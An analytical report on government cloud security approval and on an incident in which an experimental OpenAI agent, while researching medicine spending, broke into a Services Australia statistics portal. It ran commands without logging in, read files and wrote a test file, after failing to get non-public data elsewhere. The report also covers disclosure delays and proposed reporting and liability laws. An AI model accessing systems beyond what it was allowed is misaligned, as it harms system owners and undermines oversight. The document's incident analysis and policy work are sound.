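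Delay can make systems less secure. The FedRAMP announcement in February described the need for permission as one of the biggest reasons suppliers built separate government versions of their services. A supplier with two versions has to maintain both, and may improve the commercial one first. An agency waiting for approval of a new service may also have to keep using the legacy system it wanted to replace.

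FedRAMP has since become much faster. By July it had made 114 authorisations in fiscal year 2025, more than twice as many as in all of the previous year, and by its own count it had reached 144 by the end of September. It also tested 20x, a new route that relies more on automated evidence. The first pilot produced 12 initial approvals from 26 submissions. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x would open to suppliers in stages during August 2026, while the older route, Rev5, continued.

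| Date | Reported time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | More than a year on average | Authorisation |
| July 2025 | Typically under five weeks | FedRAMP's review of agency authorisations |
| September 2025 | Under 30 days | FedRAMP's final review |

The two later figures, from FedRAMP (2025) in July and FedRAMP (2025) in September, cover the programme's own review but leave out the time a supplier spends preparing its service, finding an assessor and fixing what the assessor finds. The programme's queue clearly became shorter, but the figures do not show that the whole process fell from a year to a month. A small supplier may still need many months to reach the queue.

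It is similarly unclear whether FedRAMP has cleared its backlog. It declared its traditional backlog gone in September 2025, but Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* (2026) describes a later proposal to deal with "some of the authorization backlog". The proposal would let suppliers that had made substantial progress seek certification without an agency sponsor if they submitted a complete package by 16 December 2026. The two claims may refer to different groups of suppliers. A supplier that cannot find a sponsor never joins the queue for final review, so FedRAMP could clear that queue while the supplier was still waiting.

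FedRAMP became faster partly by automating evidence and partly by no longer requiring permission before most changes. Automating evidence does little harm to security if the data is good, but without prior permission, agencies lose the chance to object before most changes happen. Dropping it still seems right for ordinary updates, because a government that wants critical patches within three days cannot also make suppliers wait three months to change their services.

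Prior review would not catch every dangerous change. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds Orion, a network management product, and used it to enter nine US federal agencies. The supplier sent out the updates through its usual channel without knowing about the code, so an official reading a change request would have seen a routine update.

The cost of strict approval also depends on how many changes need it. Suppose a department uses 40 approved services with AI inside, and each changes its model three times a year. If every change needs a reassessment that takes 15 working days, the department needs more than eight full-time assessors, at 220 working days each:

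40 × 3 × 15 = 1,800 days

1,800 / 220 ≈ 8.2

If only one change in ten needs the full reassessment and the others need half a day of standard tests, the work falls to 234 days, or about one assessor:

12 × 15 + 108 × 0.5 = 234 days

The saving depends on choosing the right twelve changes for full review. A supplier that classifies its own changes will be tempted to send too few, so the department should check a random sample of the rest.

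The burden of paperwork is harder to measure than delay. A New Zealand accreditation needs a risk plan, a security plan, an audit and a recommendation, and a busy executive can sign all of it without reading much. But the signature records who accepted the risk and what they knew, which a self-assessment score does not. Nobody appears to have compared breaches in similar departments with strict and light approval, so the claim that approval improves security rests mostly on reasoning and individual cases.

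The most useful part of security approval is that permission is withheld by default, and governments could adopt this without sending every change to a committee. For example, a department could lose its permission to keep a server on the internet if no scan had covered the server for 30 days, unless a named executive signed an exception. The department would then have to produce evidence to keep the server online, just as an analyst has to pass vetting to see SECRET files. A minor website could go offline automatically. For a benefits service, where a wrong disconnection could leave people without money, the missed scan should be reported to the executive the same day, with a short deadline for a decision.

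## The OpenAI agent incident at Services Australia

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI got into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, when OpenAI emailed a mailbox for public tip-offs. The agent seems to have done little harm, but the incident tested the server's defences, the agency's incident handling, its executives' accountability and the law on AI developers.

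### How the agent got in

OpenAI had given the agent the harmless research task of finding out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the agent used an experimental model that OpenAI was training and evaluating internally, without the full safeguards of its public products.

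The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had used the portal's public interface to run commands on the server without logging in. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server.

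OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it deleted anything or kept its access. iTnews later reported in a headline that the agent had accessed "credentials", so that point is in dispute. In November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had obtained personal information, although an investigation was continuing.

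Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated", but some of the usual controls would not have stopped it. Multi-factor authentication did not help because the agent never logged in, and patching would have worked only if the flaw was in a supplier's software and a patch existed. Isolating the server could have limited what the agent reached, and good monitoring might have shown a public website carrying out instructions it should have rejected. New Zealand's minimum standards define externally facing systems narrowly, so they might not require logs from such a site.

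The target was also unusual. A criminal has little reason to break into a site that publishes health statistics, but this one appeared to hold the answer to the agent's research question. A department that ranks its systems by their value to thieves or spies would probably put such a site near the bottom. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) later advised agencies to assess how autonomous threats might change which systems are attacked.

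### From the intrusion to the public announcement

Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament on 23 November, after a senator requested them. The table combines Information Age's account of the documents with dates the government gave.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
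| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia's public mailbox | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's cyber security team finds the email | 84 |
| 14 September | The team starts testing the flaw, and the chief information security officer (CISO) alerts other technology executives | 87 |
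| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

Ministers date the intrusion to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because it was still 18 June in the United States.

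Apparently nobody knew about the intrusion for up to 54 of the 97 days. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia. The Australian government had the information for the last 14 days.

Services Australia lost part of that fortnight to routine delays. Its staff checked the mailbox once a day, so the email went unread for almost 36 hours. They found it on a Friday afternoon and began testing the flaw on Monday. They then moved faster, and analysts worked through Monday night with repairs already under way.

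OpenAI's wording may also have slowed the response. Its email referred to a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia first checked whether the vulnerability was real. That is a sensible way to handle a researcher's tip-off about a weakness, but the email also described what the model had read and written, so it reported an intrusion as well. An intrusion raises more urgent questions, such as what the intruder took, whether it left anything behind and who else needs to know.

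ASD knew about the breach four days before the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major cyber incidents. Once the news reached ministers' offices, staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

The long delay also made OpenAI's account harder to check. Anything held only in the server's memory in June was probably gone by September, and logs help only if an agency keeps them long enough. OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence, which a criminal would not have done, but Services Australia still had to rely partly on records held by the company responsible for the breach.

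### OpenAI's evidence to Parliament

OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). A week later Kwon appeared before Parliament's joint committee on AI. He said in his opening statement that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" during internal training and evaluation (excerpted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*, 2026).

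Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thought it better to warn people with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. That reflects badly on Services Australia's monitoring and shows how much the government depended on OpenAI to report the breach.

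Wanting more facts does not justify a month's silence. OpenAI's first email was short and admitted that the review had limits, so the company could have sent something similar in August. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to make the same decision that summer about agents it was testing. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute had published an account by 5 August. OpenAI's incident was harder to find because the company had to search billions of old training and evaluation runs, but that explains only the delay before 12 August.

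Kwon gave a more convincing explanation for the choice of mailbox. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* quotes him as saying that staff saw "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He accepted that they should have gone directly to government officials. He said OpenAI had since made its incident reporting immediate and introduced a system for intervening when its agents prove capable of unauthorised actions. These changes are voluntary, and the company can reverse them.

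OpenAI's agents also targeted sites other than the Medicare portal. By the time of the hearing, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. It had also told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for further incidents. Anthropic told the same committee that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its own models and found none. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

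### The stocktake of legacy systems

On 30 September, six days after Albanese's announcement, the government ordered every department to take stock of its legacy technology. The order was Direction 002-2026 under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), so unlike the May advisory, it is binding. Departments have until about the end of March 2027 to complete the stocktake, and they must also reduce the risks from vulnerable legacy systems.

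Richard Marles, the acting home affairs minister, said the government could not wait for old systems to fail before replacing them. According to The Queenslander, he intended the order to address both deliberate attacks and accidents like OpenAI's. The government also promised to retire ageing platforms at Services Australia sooner. Three days after the agent entered the portal, the Five Eyes cyber agencies had already urged leaders to deal with legacy systems proactively, Cyber Daily reported.

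The order would have covered the Medicare portal only if Services Australia classed it as legacy. Departments must also deal with their more important systems first. This makes sense because a failure there would hurt more people, but it could leave a minor statistics site until last, even if an intruder could use it to reach another system. A department could therefore rank each old system by what it connects to as well as what it does.

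Home Affairs can also use the results to check earlier reports, because all the bodies claimed full compliance with a similar order in 2024–25. If a body now finds an old server that the first stocktake should have included, its earlier report overstated its compliance.

Nigel Phair, a former head of the Australian Federal Police's high-tech crime centre, told the news agency AAP, "The reality is you can't secure all data." A public statistics service has to be reachable to be useful, but its owner can still keep internal program files off the public server, or at least block visitors' requests from reaching them.

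### What the Rapid Review found

On the day he announced the breach, Albanese asked PM&C to review the government's arrangements. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting rules, coordination within government, the obligations of AI companies, the adequacy of existing offences and penalties, and the security of government networks. The department finished in less than seven weeks, working with the Coordinator, ASD, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Staff at these bodies knew the facts best, but ASD and Services Australia were helping to judge their own conduct, so the review has some of the weaknesses of a self-assessment.

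PM&C found that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were inadequate, although the company had been constructive since then. The timeline supports this finding.

It also found that the government's incident processes were well designed and tested for malicious attacks, but not for identifying and handling a novel incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the event was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early. PM&C concluded that technical agencies and the Coordinator should share information better. These weaknesses help explain why the news took four days to get from ASD to the Coordinator. The breach may have looked like a minor technical matter because no human attacker had stolen anything, but it was important because an AI agent had caused it.

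But novelty does not explain the unread email or the quiet weekend, because a report of an ordinary criminal break-in sent to the same mailbox at the same hour would presumably have waited just as long. Two years earlier, auditors had found Services Australia only partly effective at managing cyber incidents, as Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reported. PM&C's praise for the existing processes therefore looks too generous, at least for this agency.

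PM&C still considered security fundamentals essential but wanted agencies to use more AI in their defences, whereas the May advisory had stressed that agencies did not need the most advanced models. The incident partly supports both positions. Better server design and monitoring might have been enough without such models. But if an agent found the flaw while researching skin medicines, a similar model told to look for flaws would probably have found it too, and Services Australia could have repaired it before June.

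### What the government agreed to do

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. Several are only to consider or explore an idea, so accepting them does not commit the government to a particular rule. The table separates these from recommendations for action.

| Subject | Recommendation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including intrusions by agents | Consider |
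| Reporting | Support for timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them | Explore |
| Criminal law | Penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, a "failure to prevent" offence, or both | Consider |
| AI developers | Stronger exchange of information with frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's new Australian taskforce | Do |
| AI developers | Secondments and technical placements with those companies | Explore |
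| AI developers | Encouragement for them to set up research, training and safety work in Australia | Continue |
| Coordination | A report on how AI could affect the hazards in national crisis plans, with any changes needed | Do by the end of 2026 |
| Coordination | More capacity for the Australian AI Safety Institute to do research and evaluate models | Consider |
| Cyber security | AI training for staff, stronger basic defences and fewer systems reachable from the internet | Do |

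The recommendations on cyber security repeat much of what departments already had to do or had been told in May. The recommendations on reporting and criminal law would change more, but the government need only consider them.

Ministers went further than the review in what they announced. The government will introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that can impose significant penalties, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists six duties that the government is considering for AI companies:

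- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage the serious risks of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- adapt as standards and technology change

Until Parliament passes that legislation, another developer in OpenAI's position would be under no more obligation to report than OpenAI was in August.

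### Who was responsible for what

Services Australia, its head, the cyber agency and the developer all had some responsibility for the incident, but Australian rules defined the duties of some much more clearly than others.

| Party | Responsibility | Basis | Weakness in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Secure the portal, investigate the incident and report it | PSPF and ASD's technical guidance | It did not detect the agent, and it checked its mailbox once a day |
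| Its chief executive | Answer to the minister for the agency's security | PSPF, with some backing from public governance law | Guidance on naming an executive for AI risk leaves out other companies' agents |
| ASD | Give technical advice and help with incidents | ASD's functions in law | The Coordinator learned four days after ASD did |
| OpenAI | Avoid unauthorised access | Criminal law, which depends on intent | It had no clear duty to tell anyone |

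Services Australia had the clearest duties. It was responsible for the server regardless of who attacked it, and OpenAI's lack of malice does not excuse a weakness that a criminal could also have found. The agency told ASD on the day it confirmed the flaw, which is faster than many bodies report such flaws.

The chief executive's position shows a gap in the advice about accountability. In July the Australian Signals Directorate told organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks from malicious actors using AI and from the organisation's own use of it. OpenAI's agent falls into neither category, because OpenAI was not malicious and Services Australia was not using the agent. The CISO would have to repair the server in any case, but a named executive with a wider remit might have seen sooner that ministers needed to know.

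The same guidance recommends that executives accept brief outages of internet-facing services more often so that staff can fix vulnerabilities quickly. This suits a statistics portal because researchers can usually wait a weekend for their figures. An agency that gets a credible warning on a Friday can disconnect the site and test it on Monday.

Criminal law covers OpenAI's part in the incident poorly. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits an offence by intentionally causing access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. An AI model is not a legal person, so prosecutors would have to show that the company itself had that intention and knowledge, for example because a senior manager permitted the access or the corporate culture tolerated it. That would be difficult if, as Kwon said, nobody had directed the model to do it. In October the government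 was still considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. By November the company was not going to face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites.

Existing reporting laws mostly apply to the organisation that suffers an incident. Critical infrastructure operators must report serious cyber incidents affecting their own assets, and the Privacy Act requires organisations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold. Neither requirement covers a developer whose agent enters somebody else's server and apparently takes no personal information.

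White reported that Carly Kind, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, said AI companies calling for more regulation may not know how much the law already regulates them. Her point is reasonable, since a new AI law would not replace privacy or cyber security law. But none of the laws described here clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia what had happened in June.

### Designing a duty to report

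A reporting deadline would have had the greatest effect in August. Under a 24-hour limit like the one in the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by about 13 August, four weeks before it did.

The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because it would have started only when OpenAI noticed the intrusion. It could even discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a developer that spends US$500,000 a day searching old records will find, and have to report, more incidents than one that never searches. Australia would therefore need to combine the duty to report with a duty to monitor agents while they run and keep usable records of what they did.

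The law also has to define an incident. The agent's entry into the Medicare portal would count under almost any sensible definition, but its failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare is harder to classify. The attempt did no damage, but reporting it could have warned other health agencies. PM&C included near misses in its recommendation, though too many reports could overwhelm officials, as some British peers warned about their own bill. A reasonable test might be whether an agent tried to get around a restriction on somebody else's system.

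Whoever receives the reports needs staff on duty at all hours. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am in a mailbox that nobody was watching. Developers could notify both a national contact point and the affected organisation, so that one missed email would not delay the whole response. More than 100 notices worldwide over several months should be manageable for a national office.

### A "failure to prevent" offence

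PM&C asked the Attorney-General's Department to consider an offence that would apply if a model engages in harmful conduct and the company that developed it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors could examine how the company had trained, contained and monitored the model, and would not need to prove that the company meant to break into anything.

*澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* (葉, 2026) points out that the idea has a precedent. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company can be guilty if somebody acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Australia introduced a similar offence for foreign bribery in 2024. Both offences require a person to commit bribery first, and the law already defines bribery. A model cannot commit a crime, so the new offence would need its own definition of harmful conduct.

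Whether the proposed laws would have covered the Medicare incident depends largely on how they define harm. If harm means stolen personal data or damage to a service, OpenAI would probably have committed no offence. If unauthorised access is enough, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable steps when it let an experimental model without full safeguards reach the internet. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the laws would have covered the incident.

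Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, supports criminal liability for the people in charge because fines have not worked. "These companies are incredibly wealthy," he said. The European Union relies on fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its rules on general-purpose AI models. For a large company, 3% of turnover is a substantial sum. Walsh wants executives to risk prison, but the offence that PM&C described applies to companies and would not necessarily have that effect.

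Home affairs minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun works for a developer that ignores warnings about a model, but less well for one that tests carefully and still misses something, because nobody can yet predict everything a new model will do. Under a fair offence, courts would judge a company's precautions by what it knew at the time. The law would also need to specify who has to prove that the precautions were reasonable.

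Criminal penalties could also undermine prompt reporting. If a company's first notice can become the main evidence against it, its lawyers will tell it to wait until it has all the facts. OpenAI lost four weeks by waiting like this. PM&C suggested protections similar to Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that organisations volunteer about cyber incidents. Parliament could protect honest early reports, let police rely on other evidence, and reserve the heaviest penalties for companies that conceal an incident. OpenAI would then have taken a greater legal risk by staying silent until 10 September than by writing on 13 August with only some of the facts.
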